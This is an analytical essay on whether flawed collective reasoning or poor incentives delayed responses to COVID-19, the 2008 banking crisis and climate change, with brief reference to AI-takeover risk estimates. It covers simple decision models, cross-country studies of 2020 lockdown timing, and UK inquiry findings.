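# Did poor collective reasoning slow the response to past crises, and what does that imply for AI risk?

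## How can one tell poor reasoning from poor incentives as the cause of a slow response?

Collective reasoning is how a society gathers evidence, forms beliefs from it and uses those beliefs to make decisions. When it goes badly, a society may respond late to a danger that some of its members have already seen. Some writers on catastrophic risk explain slow responses to pandemics, economic collapse and climate change this way. A rival explanation is that the people in charge understood the danger well enough but had little to gain from acting on it. Better forecasts and scientific advice help a mistaken government much more than one that would rather leave the burden to others.

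Lukas Finnveden applies the explanation from poor reasoning to AI in *What's Important in "AI for Epistemics"?* (2024), published by the research organisation Forethought. He attributes most of the risk of AI takeover, in which AI systems seize control from people, to "unforced errors". He argues that nearly all powerful people do not want AI to take over, but many of them underestimate the chance that it will. If he expected people to hold reasonable, well-calibrated beliefs about that chance, his own probability of a takeover would more than halve. (People are well calibrated if the things they give a 10% chance happen about one time in ten.) This estimate is a personal judgement, not derived from a model or from past cases. He also allows that better beliefs might not remove the danger of a race between states whose leaders think losing is about as much worse than winning as a takeover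 is worse than losing. Even then, he is fairly optimistic that the states would find a way to stop if everyone involved put the chance of a takeover at 20% or more.

No AI takeover has happened, so nobody can check such an estimate against one. Past crises are the natural place to look instead, and three come up most often.

Health authorities in the Chinese city of Wuhan announced a cluster of unexplained pneumonia cases on 31 December 2019, and the World Health Organization declared an international emergency a month later. The UK government announced its first stringent restrictions on 16 March 2020 and a lockdown on 23 March. Hallett, who chairs the public inquiry into the UK's response, called February 2020 "a lost month" in *Module 2 Report* and concluded that a lockdown one week earlier would have cut deaths in England's first wave by 48%, or about 23,000.

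The financial crisis took longer to develop. Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, warned central bankers in August 2005 that new financial instruments might be making the system more fragile. American house prices stopped rising the next year, and mortgage defaults spread through 2007. The US Congress did not authorise its $700 billion rescue of the banks until October 2008, after the investment bank Lehman Brothers failed.

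The delay on climate change has lasted decades. A committee of the US National Academy of Sciences estimated in 1979 that doubling the carbon dioxide in the air would warm the planet by about 3°C. Governments adopted a framework convention in 1992 and the Paris Agreement in 2015, yet annual carbon dioxide emissions from fossil fuels are more than 50% higher than in 1990.

In a 2024 interview on the 80,000 Hours podcast, the researcher Carl Shulman described failures of knowledge at every stage of the first of these cases, from the earliest patients in Wuhan to the later campaigns against vaccines. He argued that trustworthy AI advisers could have prevented most of the damage. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, objected that politics is about power as well as understanding, and that a party that gains from a rival's failure could ask the same advisers how to cause it.

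Elizabeth Seger argues in several works that handling crises depends on what she calls epistemic security, a society's collective ability to produce and use reliable information. Seger, Avin and colleagues (2020), in *Tackling threats to informed decision-making in democratic societies*, call reliable information crucial to collective action on a pandemic or on climate change. Seger (2023), in *Should Epistemic Security Be a Priority GCR Cause Area?* (GCR stands for global catastrophic risk), adds that a society needs a minimum level of epistemic security to prepare for crises at all, and that this minimum is rising. In *Epistemic Security for Crisis Resilience* (2026), she extends the argument to economic collapse. The 2020 and 2026 reports rest on workshops in which experts worked through hypothetical crises, which can show how bad information might slow a response but not that it did so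 in 2008 or 2020.

Yang and Sandberg (2023), in *Collective Intelligence as Infrastructure for Reducing Broad Global Catastrophic Risks*, go further and argue that the usual framing of these problems as failures of coordination, in which each party does what suits it and all end up worse off, is too narrow. They ask instead how a group can process scattered information well enough to reach common goals. They grant that conflicting interests are a central issue, and respond with the example of a school of fish. Each fish senses only its own surroundings and prefers its own direction, yet the school responds to a far wider environment than any one fish can sense. The analogy works as long as every fish gains by staying with the school, but a region that must close its coal mines does not gain in this way, and more information about the climate does not change that.

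### Epistemic, incentive and capacity causes

An epistemic cause of delay is something people believed or failed to learn. It can be ignorance, miscalibration (holding a belief with more or less confidence than the evidence supports), a wrong framing of the problem, or disputed or suppressed facts. An incentive cause lies in who gains or loses from acting, whatever people believe. A capacity cause is a lack of means or authority, such as tests, staff or legal powers. A factor counts as a cause here if changing it would have changed the effect, a definition by the epidemiologists MacMahon and Pugh that appears in *Educational note: types of causes*.

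The line between epistemic and incentive causes is the hardest to draw. Shulman suggests that local officials in Wuhan may have slowed news of the outbreak from reaching their superiors because a panic could have hurt their careers. If so, leaders in Beijing lacked facts (an epistemic cause) because their subordinates had a reason to withhold them (an incentive cause). This is information suppression, in which officials withhold or distort bad news within or outside their own government. Motivated reasoning, which means judging evidence by whether its conclusion is welcome, mixes the two causes within one person. Finnveden writes that self-serving forces distort people's beliefs today, and he suggests in a footnote that ambiguous evidence lets people believe what they prefer while still thinking of themselves as truth-seekers.

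Suppression and motivated reasoning count as epistemic causes because they are failures of belief, but incentives produce them, and that affects the remedy. An official who simply hasn't heard of an outbreak needs to be told about it. If believing in the outbreak would hurt the official, however, they may find a reason to doubt the report, and the facts won't do much good until the incentive to doubt them changes.

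The American testing failure of early 2020 is hard to classify as either an epistemic or a capacity failure. Shulman recalls that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), the US public health agency, developed its own test, got it wrong, and meanwhile prevented others from testing. Local health officers could not trace contacts or even see how far the virus had spread, because they lacked a working test and permission to test. Better reasoning would have helped them only a little, since even a perfect reasoner without tests would have known that there was danger but not where it was.

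Whether a delay came from incentives or from a lack of capacity can depend on whose delay one is explaining, as the 2008 rescue of the American banks shows. In September 2008 the US Treasury had no authority to buy the banks' bad assets, and on 29 September the House of Representatives voted down the bill that would have granted it. Every member of the House faced an election five weeks later, and many voters detested the idea of rescuing banks. The House passed an amended bill on 3 October. The Treasury was slow because it lacked the legal power to act. Congress could have granted that power at any time, and its delay was at least partly due to incentives.

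### A decision with two defects

A simple model distinguishes the two causes precisely. Suppose a danger has a 10% chance of causing a loss of 100, and preventing that loss would cost 4. The expected benefit of acting is 10, so a society that knew the true probability and cared about the whole loss would act.

Real decision-makers may fall short in two ways. They may believe in a lower probability, and they may count only a share of the loss, because the rest falls on other people, other countries or the next government. A decision-maker acts if

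believed probability × share of the loss counted × 100 > 4.

The table gives the left-hand side for a decision-maker who believes either the true 10% or a mistaken 2%, and who counts either the whole loss or only 30% of it.

| | Counts the whole loss (share 1) | Counts 30% of the loss (share 0.3) |
|---|---|---|
| Believes 10% (accurate) | 10: acts | 3: does not act |
| Believes 2% (too low) | 2: does not act | 0.6: does not act |

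The decision-maker who believes 2% and counts the whole loss waits only because her estimate is too low, so accurate information would be enough to make her act. The one who believes 10% and counts 30% of the loss already has the right probability and waits only because of her incentives. She would act if she had to bear more than 40% of the loss. Information could change her decision only by misleading her, because with a 30% share she acts only if she believes the probability is above 13.3%, which is higher than the true 10%.

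When both defects are present the figure is 0.6. Correcting only the belief raises it to 3, and correcting only the share raises it to 2, neither of which is enough to make the decision-maker act. Correcting both raises it to 10, which is enough. An investigator who imagines her with better information, and sees that she would still have waited, might conclude that ignorance played no part. Imagining her with better incentives could lead to the same mistake about incentives. Epidemiologists know this problem too. Gatto and Campbell (2010), in *Redundant causation from a sufficient cause perspective*, describe patients who have acquired two complete sets of causes for the same illness, so that removing either set alone would not have prevented it. They point out that a true cause can then, under some circumstances, appear not to be a cause.

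One cannot divide a delay into, say, 60% poor reasoning and 40% poor incentives, because timely action needs an adequate belief, an adequate stake and adequate means all at once. Wensink, Westendorp and Baudisch (2014), in *The causal pie model*, illustrate the problem with an example from the epidemiologist Kenneth Rothman. A lamp needs a bulb, a wire, a closed switch, a power grid and a power source to shine. Removing any of the five would put the light out, so each is fully responsible for it and the causes add up to 500%. Similar percentages have been misread in medicine. According to *What Does the Population Attributable Fraction Mean?*, reports that the main known risk factors account for about 25% of breast cancer have served to suggest that the remaining 75% is not understood, as though the shares of all causes had to total 100%.

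Crises usually build up, so the timing of a government's response is often what matters. Suppose the evidence justifies a 1% probability of disaster at the start, and this figure doubles every week. A government that has accurate beliefs and counts the whole loss acts after two weeks, when the probability passes 4%. If it counts only 30% of the loss, it acts after 3.7 weeks. If it instead always believes one-fifth of the justified probability, it acts after 4.3 weeks. With both defects, it acts after 6.1 weeks, because the two delays add up when the probability doubles steadily. The value of fixing either defect depends on the deadline. If action is useful only within three weeks, both must be fixed, but if it is still useful at five weeks, fixing either one is enough.

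In the model, a government with less capacity faces a higher cost of acting. One with a working system of tests and contact tracing might hold back an epidemic at a cost of 4, whereas one without it can only lock down, at a cost of perhaps 12. The second government will wait even if its beliefs are accurate and it takes every death into account. Hallett describes this kind of link in the UK, where flawed planning had left a test and trace system inadequate for a pandemic, the four governments did not take the steps needed, and a national lockdown became more likely.

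How much of a loss people take into account can depend on their beliefs, because they misjudge how far a disaster will reach them. Much of Shulman's argument about COVID-19 relies on this. The AI advisers he imagines appeal to leaders' self-interest. They tell the Chinese leadership how badly an uncontrolled outbreak would damage the party, and they tell an American president which delays will hurt his chances of re-election. That answers part of Wiblin's objection, since a selfish leader who learns that he has more to lose than he thought will act sooner. It doesn't help when a leader correctly judges that he has little to lose. Shulman's remarks on vaccine purchases come close to such a case. An official who pays for a vaccine that then fails risks embarrassment, while one who gets a good vaccine out a few months earlier can expect much less credit than the lives saved would warrant.

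Finnveden's claim belongs in the left-hand column of the table. He assumes that powerful people would lose along with everyone else in a takeover, and so already take most of the loss into account. If so, correcting the belief is enough. Whether past crises also belong there depends on the evidence.

### What evidence can separate the causes

Three of the four cells of the table contain the same behaviour, inaction, so studying the behaviour more closely will not tell them apart. In *Measuring Expectations*, Manski (2004) raised this problem for economics in general, which had long tried to infer what people want from what they choose. His example is the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to divide a sum of money and both get nothing if the other refuses. Proposers often offer half, and experimenters had taken this as a sign that people like fairness. Manski worked out the best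 offer for six imaginary proposers, who combined two sets of preferences (purely selfish, or caring equally for both players) with three sets of expectations about which offers the other player would accept. Four of the six offer exactly half, and two of those four are selfish but expect a low offer to be refused.

Manski found the reverse mistake in research on schooling. If young people ignore their own ability when they estimate what an education will earn them, a researcher who assumes that they consider it may conclude that they do not care about earnings. A historian who assumes that ministers knew what their scientists knew can likewise mistake ignorance for indifference. Manski's remedy was to collect other data, above all by asking people directly how likely they thought different outcomes were. Hardly anyone asks ministers this during a crisis, so research on past delays has to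 rely on substitutes for such data.

The most direct of these are the private minutes, diaries, messages and transcripts that people produced before they knew the outcome. The Federal Open Market Committee (FOMC), which sets US monetary policy, publishes full transcripts of its meetings after about five years, and few bodies have left a better record of what they believed. Such records also offer some protection against hindsight bias, the tendency to overestimate, after an event, how predictable it was.

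If written records show that a decision-maker held an accurate belief, had the means to act and still waited, they point strongly to incentives. If they show that she underestimated the risk, the cause is less clear. She may have been in either cell of the table's lower row, and in one of them an accurate estimate would not have changed her decision. The wording of records can also be hard to interpret, and Manski wanted numbers because words are vague. A "significant" risk in a set of minutes might mean 2% to one member and 10% to another, which is the difference between the table's rows. People who expect publication also choose their words with readers in mind, and a motivated reasoner will sincerely write down a convenient belief.

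Private conduct offers a check on such statements. A banker who sells his own house, or an official who moves her family out of a city, bears the full loss if the decision is wrong, so the choice shows what that person believes with the incentive problem largely removed. If insiders protected themselves while their institutions carried on, it is hard to argue that they didn't know about the danger. Insiders who kept their own money in the assets they were selling probably believed in them.

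Private precautions are limited evidence of why a response was slow. If a precaution costs 1 and prevents a private loss of 100, it is worth taking at any probability above 1%. People who believe the probability is 2% and people who believe it is 10% will therefore both take it, and only a more expensive precaution would distinguish them. People may also have unrelated reasons for what looks like a precaution, such as selling a house because they are moving. And the beliefs of a few insiders may never have reached the board or cabinet that made the decision.

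It is more revealing to compare the same actor before and after learning, because the person, the office and many of the pressures stay the same while the belief changes. If she acts promptly once she has the facts, the lack of them was delaying her. This comparison can separate the two cells of the lower row, provided that she really believes the new information. In the UK, for example, Hallett found that by the autumn of 2020 the governments had better scientific understanding, better data, more testing capacity and ample warning of a second wave, yet repeated many of the failings of the spring. So neither ignorance nor a shortage of tests seems to be the whole explanation for the spring. Ignorance may still have done harm in February, since the governments may have had both ignorance and poor incentives then and corrected only the ignorance. Other things had also changed by the autumn,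 including the public's patience and knowledge of the harm a lockdown does.

One way is to compare actors who had the same information but different incentives and institutions. In early 2020 the four governments of the UK all knew of a reasonable worst case in which up to 80% of the population would be infected, and all four were slow to respond. Their responses differed more that autumn. Scotland moved quickly with strict local measures and avoided a nationwide lockdown that season, according to Hallett, while Wales imposed its short "circuit breaker" lockdown too late to reduce infections by much. Such differences suggest that something other than the available facts affected the responses. But the governments may still have drawn different conclusions from those facts, because two governments can read the same report and come away with different probabilities.

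A subtler mistake is to treat whatever varies as the only cause. Wensink and colleagues illustrate it with phenylketonuria, a metabolic disease that requires both a mutated gene and a diet containing a particular amino acid. Everyone on Earth eats the amino acid, so genes explain all the variation in who falls ill. On an imaginary planet where everyone carried the mutation and diets differed, diet would explain all of it, although the disease would be the same. Now suppose that every government counts only 30% of some loss. Governments that correctly put its probability at 10% do not act, and the few that do act overestimate it, at 15% for instance. In a comparison of these governments, belief would explain the whole difference between them. The incentive that held the others back would not show up, because it is the same everywhere.

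The remaining cases are those where experts agreed, the public had heard of the danger, and no serious party disputed it. If action quickly followed agreement, doubt had probably been delaying it. If action still took years, the obstacle must have been the distribution of costs or a lack of means. The weakness of this evidence is that interests affect when agreement is reached. An industry that would lose from regulation has a reason to keep disputing the facts, and it may stop once it has found a cheap substitute for its product. The substitute then makes both agreement and action easier, and an observer may wrongly credit the science for the response.

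## Why did some countries act sooner than others against COVID-19?

Early 2020 comes close to a natural experiment, in which circumstances rather than researchers vary the suspected cause. By 30 January, when the World Health Organization declared an international emergency, governments could read broadly the same public reports about the virus. They differed in wealth, institutions, health systems and dependence on trade, and acted weeks apart. Taiwan started checking passengers from Wuhan on 31 December. El Salvador announced on 11 March that it would close its schools, before it had confirmed any cases. Singapore kept its schools open until early April, 75 days after its first case.

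If countries had the same information, something else should explain why some acted sooner. Several groups of researchers have compared countries statistically to find out what. They mostly agree that richer and more capable governments were slower to impose restrictions, contrary to what one might expect, but they disagree about much else.

### Confidence, cost and information in the OECD

Bel, Gasulla and Mazaira‐Font (2021), in *The Effect of Health and Economic Costs on Governments’ Policy Responses*, studied the 36 members of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, and then repeated the main tests with nine more European states. They measured how many cases per million people each country had diagnosed by the time its government had at least two "hard measures" in force, such as closing borders, schools or shops, banning public events and imposing curfews. The average was 68 cases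 per million, but some governments acted when they knew of almost none, and one waited until it had 380 per million.

Their theory starts from a government that is rational and cares only about its people's welfare. In each period it chooses between soft measures, such as testing travellers, and hard measures, which slow the virus more but cost lost production. People die when infections exceed what the health system can treat. The government adopts hard measures if

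deaths it expects to avoid × cost of each death > production it expects to lose.

A government that expects its hospitals to overflow gains nothing by waiting. Suppose hospitals can treat 100 patients, 50 people are infected, and infections triple in each period under soft measures and halve under hard ones. If the government uses hard measures first and soft ones second, infections fall from 50 to 25 and then rise to 75, which the hospitals can handle. In the opposite order, infections rise from 50 to 150 and then fall to 75. The restrictions and the final number of infections are the same in both cases, but in the second, 50 patients go without proper treatment. A government in this model therefore delays only if it underestimates the danger or overestimates its health system, both of which are epistemic causes.

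The data fitted the theory's main predictions. Governments that spent more on health per person acted later, presumably because they trusted their health systems. So did governments of countries that relied more on trade and tourism, which restrictions hurt most. A government acted sooner if other countries had imposed hard measures before its own first case. In the basic estimates, 10% more health spending goes with about 20% more cases per million when a government acted, and each extra country already under hard measures goes with about 47% fewer.

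Bel and colleagues then calculated how much each factor contributed to the model's predictions. Trade and tourism together account for 37.0%, health spending for 26.6% and the number of countries already under hard measures for 19.5%. Whether a state was unitary or federal accounts for 11.0%, with unitary states acting later. Distance from Wuhan accounts for 5.9%, with more distant countries acting later. The governing party's ideology, the prime minister's gender and the public's trust in politicians made no detectable difference.

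These percentages are shares of the model's predictions, not of the delay, although Bel and colleagues describe the 26.6% for health spending as a share of the delay. The percentages add up to 100% because the method divides the total among the factors in the model. A factor left out of the model gets no share, and neither would anything that held back every government equally, as with diet in the phenylketonuria example.

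Bel and colleagues conclude that governments misjudged the situation. The researchers reason that since governments eventually imposed hard measures, with full information they would have imposed them early, regardless of their health budgets or tourist industries. Both did affect the timing, so the researchers infer that overconfidence and fear of economic damage must have caused delay. But this argument assumes that governments cared about every death. As in the simple model of the previous section, a government with accurate beliefs that counted only some of the deaths would also have acted late, and later still where restrictions cost more. The finding that governments with more to lose economically acted later therefore fits either explanation.

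The most direct test of whether leaders acted out of political self-interest gave inconsistent results. Among the 36 OECD countries, governments that faced an election sooner also acted sooner. A government whose next election was twice as far away had about 50% more cases per million when it acted. This relationship disappeared when Bel and colleagues added the nine other countries, and they dropped election timing from their final model. This is weak evidence for or against the idea that leaders acted to survive politically, because the result depended on whether those nine countries were included.

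The measures are also indirect. Tourism stands for the expected cost of restrictions, but tourists also bring infections, so a popular destination may have had more outbreaks before its government could act. If two governments each take ten days to decide, but cases double every five days in one country and every two and a half days in the other, the first government acts after a fourfold increase and the second after a sixteenfold one. Testing also distorts the count. If two countries act at the same number of infections, one that detects a third of them will seem to have waited longer than one that detects a tenth, and countries that spend more on health may well test more.

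The measure of information has a similar weakness. Most OECD governments imposed restrictions within the same few weeks of March, so a country with a late first case had less time to accumulate cases before then, whether or not it had learned from other countries. Bel and colleagues accept that their design cannot support strong causal claims.

### Why capable governments waited

Toshkov, Carroll and Yesilkagit (2021), in *Government capacity, societal trust or party preferences*, asked a similar question about up to 31 European states. They measured the timing of school closures and national lockdowns both by the number of confirmed cases and by days since the first case. The results were mostly the same, which makes it less likely that differences in testing produced the whole pattern.

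Governments that rank higher on a World Bank index of effectiveness closed schools later. A score one standard deviation higher (roughly the typical distance of a country from the average) was associated with almost three times as many cases when schools closed. The difference was larger still for countries whose citizens trust one another more. Governments that regularly consult outside experts early in their decisions were also slower, as were countries with higher scores on the Global Health Security Index, which rates readiness for epidemics.

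Toshkov and colleagues suggest that capacity gave governments false confidence, while weaker governments knew that they could not cope with a major outbreak and acted fast. Some public statements fit this. On 10 March the Spanish prime minister, Pedro Sánchez, and the French president, Emmanuel Macron, both presented their robust health systems as the best preparation. Both held at the time that they did not need a lockdown, but within a week both had ordered one. By contrast, when El Salvador's president, Nayib Bukele, closed the schools, he said that Italy, South Korea and Germany were not prepared for the pandemic and that El Salvador was much less prepared. However, public statements are weaker evidence of what leaders believed than private minutes would be.

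Another explanation is that capable governments waited to impose closures because they had alternatives. Singapore's education minister said in early 2020 that the country still had options and had not been forced into sudden closures as others had. Across about 150 countries, more effective governments closed schools later but introduced measures such as testing and contact tracing sooner, so some apparent delays were choices to use other tools. In a simple model, a government without tests waits longer because its only tool is an expensive lockdown. Yet in early 2020, many such governments acted first. Governments with weak hospitals can also expect more deaths if they wait, and that seems to have mattered more in these countries than the expense of a lockdown.

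Toshkov and colleagues report that some of the governments with less capacity, mainly in eastern Europe, became overconfident after their success in the spring of 2020 and were late to restrict again when the second wave came that autumn. They understood the virus better than in March but acted later in the wave. This suggests that the lesson a government takes from experience can matter more than how much information it has. But Toshkov and colleagues did not test this statistically, and a second lockdown may have been harder to impose on people who had already endured one.

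Toshkov and colleagues tested more than two dozen factors, most of them one at a time, across only 31 countries, so their results cannot settle much. Government effectiveness, trust, freedom and wealth all tend to be higher in western Europe than in eastern Europe, so the separate results partly reflect the same difference between the two regions. They also checked whether the virus had reached the more effective governments first. After they controlled for the date of the first case, national income and hospital capacity, more effective governments still tended to close schools later, although the relationship was weaker.

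Readiness scores did no better at predicting how well countries fared. *Pandemic preparedness and COVID-19* (Bollyky, Hulland and colleagues, 2022) compared 177 countries and territories from January 2020 to September 2021, adjusting for conditions that governments cannot quickly change, such as the age of the population, income and altitude. Neither the Global Health Security Index nor the WHO's evaluations of preparedness were meaningfully associated with infection rates or with the share of infected people who died. Burundi, the Philippines and the Dominican Republic all scored low and kept both rates low. Bollyky and colleagues infer that such scores miss the effects of poor leadership and dysfunctional politics. They also note that the scores were designed to find gaps in a country's defences, not to predict outcomes.

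Countries with more trust between people, or more trust in government, had fewer infections. If the association is causal, raising trust between people everywhere to at least Denmark's level would have cut infections worldwide by about 40%, and doing the same for trust in government would have cut them by about 13%. That is a big assumption, because the comparison can't show what caused what, and it left 61% of the variation in infection rates unexplained. The infection figures are also model estimates.

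Higher trust was therefore associated with later restrictions in Europe and with fewer infections worldwide. This could be because people in trusting societies keep their distance voluntarily, so their governments have less need to order it. If so, the date of a lockdown is a poor measure of how quickly such a society responded.

### Copying the neighbours

In two weeks of March 2020, four of the five most common measures spread to about 80% of OECD countries, although their epidemics, hospitals and populations were very different. Sebhatu, Wennberg and colleagues attribute much of this spread to imitation (*Explaining the homogeneous diffusion of COVID-19 nonpharmaceutical interventions across heterogeneous countries*, 2020). They modelled the rate at which each of 36 OECD countries adopted measures such as school closures, bans on public events and limits on movement. Each country in the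 same region that had already adopted a measure raised that rate by 32%. A country's own death rate did little to predict adoption, and replacing deaths with confirmed cases did not change the main results.

Neighbours might also lock down together because the same wave of infections reached them at the same time. Controlling for reported deaths or cases doesn't rule this out, because deaths lag weeks behind infections and reported cases missed many infections. Sebhatu and colleagues found a weaker relationship when they counted adoptions across the whole OECD instead of within a region. They had expected this because governments compare themselves most closely with their neighbours, but it could also be because viruses spread most easily between neighbours.

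If governments did copy one another, they may have done so for different reasons. A health ministry with little evidence of its own may reasonably treat Italy's lockdown as a sign that the danger is serious. A prime minister may follow neighbouring countries even without becoming more worried about the virus, because a leader who holds out alone will be blamed if hospitals fill up.

The same ambiguity affects Bel and colleagues' estimates for OECD countries, in which they treat the number of countries already under hard measures as information. That number predicted the speed of a government's response better than the number of countries with cases did, and they infer that governments learned more from each other's decisions than from any other source. But leaders looking for political cover would also have responded more to other countries' lockdowns than to their case counts. So the 19.5%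 that Bel and colleagues assign to information may include some of the effect of incentives.

### Where the studies disagree

The three statistical studies of rich countries conflict on several points. The table shows whether each factor was associated with sooner or later action. A dash means the factor was not in the main analysis.

| Factor | Bel and colleagues | Toshkov and colleagues | Sebhatu and colleagues |
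|---|---|---|---|
| Higher health spending | later | later | – |
| More hospital beds | – | sooner | later |
| Federal state | sooner | later | – |
| More democracy or freedom | no effect | later | later |
| Coalition government | no effect | no effect | – |
| Right-wing governing party | no effect | sooner | – |

The studies that disagree about federal states include very few of them, with eight in the OECD sample and four in the European one (Austria, Belgium, Germany and Switzerland). They also define action differently. Toshkov and colleagues counted only closures and lockdowns that applied nationwide, while Bel and colleagues accepted that some hard measures might not. If regional governments acted first, a federal country could look quicker under the looser definition than under the stricter one.

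The link between democracy and delay depends on which countries are compared. Sebhatu and colleagues found that more democratic OECD members acted later, but most members score close to the OECD average of 83 out of 100 on the democracy index they used. Their main model also leaves out administrative effectiveness, which tends to accompany democracy in rich countries. Some of the slowness they attribute to democracy may therefore come from the kind of administration that established democracies have. Across about 170 countries, more democratic governments closed schools sooner than less democratic ones with similarly effective administrations. Toshkov and colleagues also had difficulty separating related factors in Europe, where freedom no longer predicted delay once they included trust between people in the same model.

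Sorsa and Kivikoski (2023), in *COVID-19 and democracy*, reviewed 94 early articles on the subject and concluded only that democracy appears to have a significant effect on some aspects of the response. With such small samples of countries, each estimate also depends heavily on which other factors are in the model. Toshkov and colleagues mostly examined factors one at a time, whereas Sebhatu and colleagues used ten at once to explain the behaviour of 36 countries. That difference could be enough to reverse the estimated effect of hospital beds.

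Toshkov and colleagues found no significant effect of coalitions, minority governments or second chambers of parliament on how soon governments acted, although all three make it harder to pass a law. They suggest this is because most governments had used emergency measures to concentrate decisions in a small executive group. If so, a lack of legal authority probably did not hold European governments back in March 2020.

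### Taiwan and South Korea

Many people attribute early action in East Asia to experience with SARS, the coronavirus disease that spread from China in 2003, and with the related disease MERS. Sebhatu and colleagues found that Canada was the only OECD member with more than 100 SARS cases, so statistical comparisons of rich countries can hardly test this explanation. Canada did not bar most foreign travellers until mid-March 2020, so experience of one epidemic does not guarantee an early response to the next.

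Taiwan is the clearest case of early action. *Suppression of the alpha, delta, and omicron variants of SARS-Cov-2 in Taiwan* dates Taiwan's first border measure to one day after the first reported case in China and 21 days before Taiwan's own first case. On average, 49 other countries and territories introduced their first border measure 50 days after the first case in China and six days after their own. This comparison makes Taiwan's early response look somewhat stronger than it was. Taiwan's first case came on 21 January, so its first measure must have been the checks on passengers from Wuhan that began on 31 December. It did not bar foreigners who had recently been in mainland China until 7 February.

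Taiwan already had equipment and procedures from the SARS outbreak. Its airports had used infrared cameras to detect fever since 2004, according to *A pre-symptomatic incubation model for precision strategies of screening, quarantine, and isolation*. In January 2020 officials updated infection controls from 2003 and a government laboratory began work on test kits, according to *Policy Decisions and Use of Information Technology to Fight Coronavirus Disease, Taiwan*. Taiwan opened its epidemic command centre on 20 January under the Communicable Disease Control Act, which Lin, Wu and Wu (2020), in *Reimagining the Administrative State in Times of Global Health Crisis*, describe as the framework for action in health emergencies. A week later, doctors could see whether a patient had been to a high-risk area, because officials had linked health insurance records to customs data. *The Outcome and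 Implications of Public Precautionary Measures in Taiwan* reports that the link took two days to build.

On 31 December 2019, China reported 27 cases of an unidentified pneumonia. Any government with direct flights from Wuhan could have sent staff on board to look for sick passengers. Taiwan did so because its officials took seriously the possibility that these cases were the start of another SARS. *Tourism under the Early Phase of COVID-19 in Four APEC Economies* reports that from 5 January, Taiwan screened travellers from Wuhan who had a fever or a cough for 26 viruses, including SARS and MERS. Taiwan's vice-president, Chen Chien-jen, was an epidemiologist who had run the health ministry during the SARS epidemic. This fits the finding that European governments closed schools sooner when their health minister or prime minister had medical training.

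The timing suggests that beliefs explain why Taiwan started early, and that much of what it could do next depended on its capacity. Checks on board aircraft would have achieved little without tests, quarantine rules and a way to trace travellers.

Incentives probably helped too. Taiwan trades heavily with mainland China, so by Bel and colleagues' reasoning it should have responded slowly. But many Taiwanese voters distrusted Beijing, which made it politically easier to restrict visitors from the mainland. Officials also remembered that Chinese authorities had concealed the early spread of SARS, so they had reason to doubt Beijing's reassurances in January 2020.

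South Korea's experience came from MERS, which spread through its hospitals in 2015 and killed 38 people there. The government then created a procedure for approving unlicensed tests in an emergency. In late January 2020, with only a handful of confirmed cases, health officials asked manufacturers to start work on tests, and the regulator approved the first commercial kit on 4 February. The procedure mattered, but it cannot fully explain the early response, because American regulators had a similar power and at first used it only for the government's own faulty test. The 2015 outbreak had also led South Korean officials to expect that they would need tests on a large scale. Because experience had changed both their powers and their beliefs, the South Korean case cannot show whether either change alone would have been enough.

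## Did governments that knew more in 2020 act sooner?

The UK is the best-documented case for comparing how a government acted before and after it learned more, because Hallett's inquiry could compel witnesses and obtain private messages, diaries and minutes. Its Module 1 report (July 2024) covers the country's pandemic preparations, and its Module 2 report (November 2025) covers ministers' decisions.

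### What the UK government learned in March

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), a panel that advises ministers during a crisis, first met about the virus on 22 January 2020 (Hallett 2025, *Modules 2, 2A, 2B, 2C*). Graham Medley, an epidemic modeller on SAGE, testified three years later that it was clear as early as February that the National Health Service (NHS) would be overwhelmed, and that civil servants would have known of these concerns (BBC News, *February warning Covid could swamp NHS, inquiry told*). Hindsight may have affected his memory, but his account fits the worst-case scenario that all four governments already had.

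They did not know how soon it would happen. The UK Covid-19 Inquiry's *Module 2 Report ‘In Brief’ summary* says limited testing and poor surveillance hid how far the virus had spread. On 12 March the government's chief scientific adviser, Patrick Vallance, said the UK was about four weeks behind Italy, but the true gap was closer to two.

Ministers also believed that the country was well prepared. *Covid Inquiry* (Markson, 2025) reports the finding that the health secretary, Matt Hancock, misled the prime minister's office about his department's ability to cope, and that its top official, Chris Wormald, did not correct him. Hallett's Module 1 report traced some of the false confidence to planning done years earlier. The UK had prepared mainly for influenza, and its plans focused more on dealing with the harm from a spreading virus than on stopping the spread. Hallett found that "groupthink",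 in which a group settles on a view and stops challenging it, had often weakened the advice ministers received. She recommended that outside "red teams" regularly look for flaws in the plans.

Ignorance explains only some of the hesitation. Containment had failed by 12 March, but SAGE's experts did not advise a change because they did not know how widely the virus was spreading. BBC News reports that Chris Whitty, England's chief medical officer, also did not want the UK to be the first country to abandon containment and preferred to wait until the World Health Organization accepted that there was a pandemic. Hallett calls this the wrong approach. Whitty's reluctance resembles the copying between neighbouring countries, in which a government may be looking for evidence or for political cover.

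By 13 March it was clear that there were several times more cases than previously thought. The government advised people to stay away from others on 16 March and ordered them to stay at home on 23 March.

On 16 March Neil Ferguson's team at Imperial College London published the report that many people credit with this change of course. The team simulated the population of Great Britain, assuming that each infected person would at first infect 2.4 others and that 0.9% of those infected would die. The team estimated that if nobody did anything, about 81% of people would catch the virus and 510,000 would die. "Mitigation", which meant isolating the sick, quarantining their households and keeping older people away from others, would halve the deaths, but demand for intensive care would still peak at eight times hospital capacity. Only "suppression", which meant distancing the whole population,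 could keep demand within that capacity, and it might have to continue on and off until a vaccine was available.

The team wrote that it had reached this conclusion only in the previous few days. Data from Italy and the UK had doubled the estimate of how many patients would need intensive care, and the NHS had become more certain how many it could treat. This is good evidence that mistaken beliefs slowed the response, because ministers dropped their plan for a manageable wave of infections soon after learning that the wave would not be manageable. According to BBC News, Vallance told the inquiry that scientists had been wrong to think they could time restrictions precisely enough to produce a manageable one.

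However, some of the relevant information had reached the prime minister's office sooner. According to the UK Covid-19 Inquiry's hearing transcript *22 November 2023* (2023), on 10 March Ferguson emailed an adviser there a paper on when to introduce restrictions. He was extremely keen for the prime minister, Boris Johnson, to see and understand it. Information that has reached only an adviser does not yet affect a government's decisions.

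A lack of preparation also played a part. Hallett found that none of the four governments had planned for a possible lockdown, so they had to work out its rules and consequences as they went along.

### What the figure of 23,000 assumes

Hallett's estimate that a lockdown one week earlier would have prevented about 23,000 deaths comes from Knock and colleagues (2021), a team that included Ferguson. They fitted a model of transmission in care homes and the wider community to English data, then reran it with the restrictions starting a week earlier. First-wave deaths fell from 48,600 to 25,600 in the model, with a 95% range of 15,900 to 38,400 for the lower figure, so the earlier lockdown could have saved anywhere from about 10,000 to 33,000 lives.

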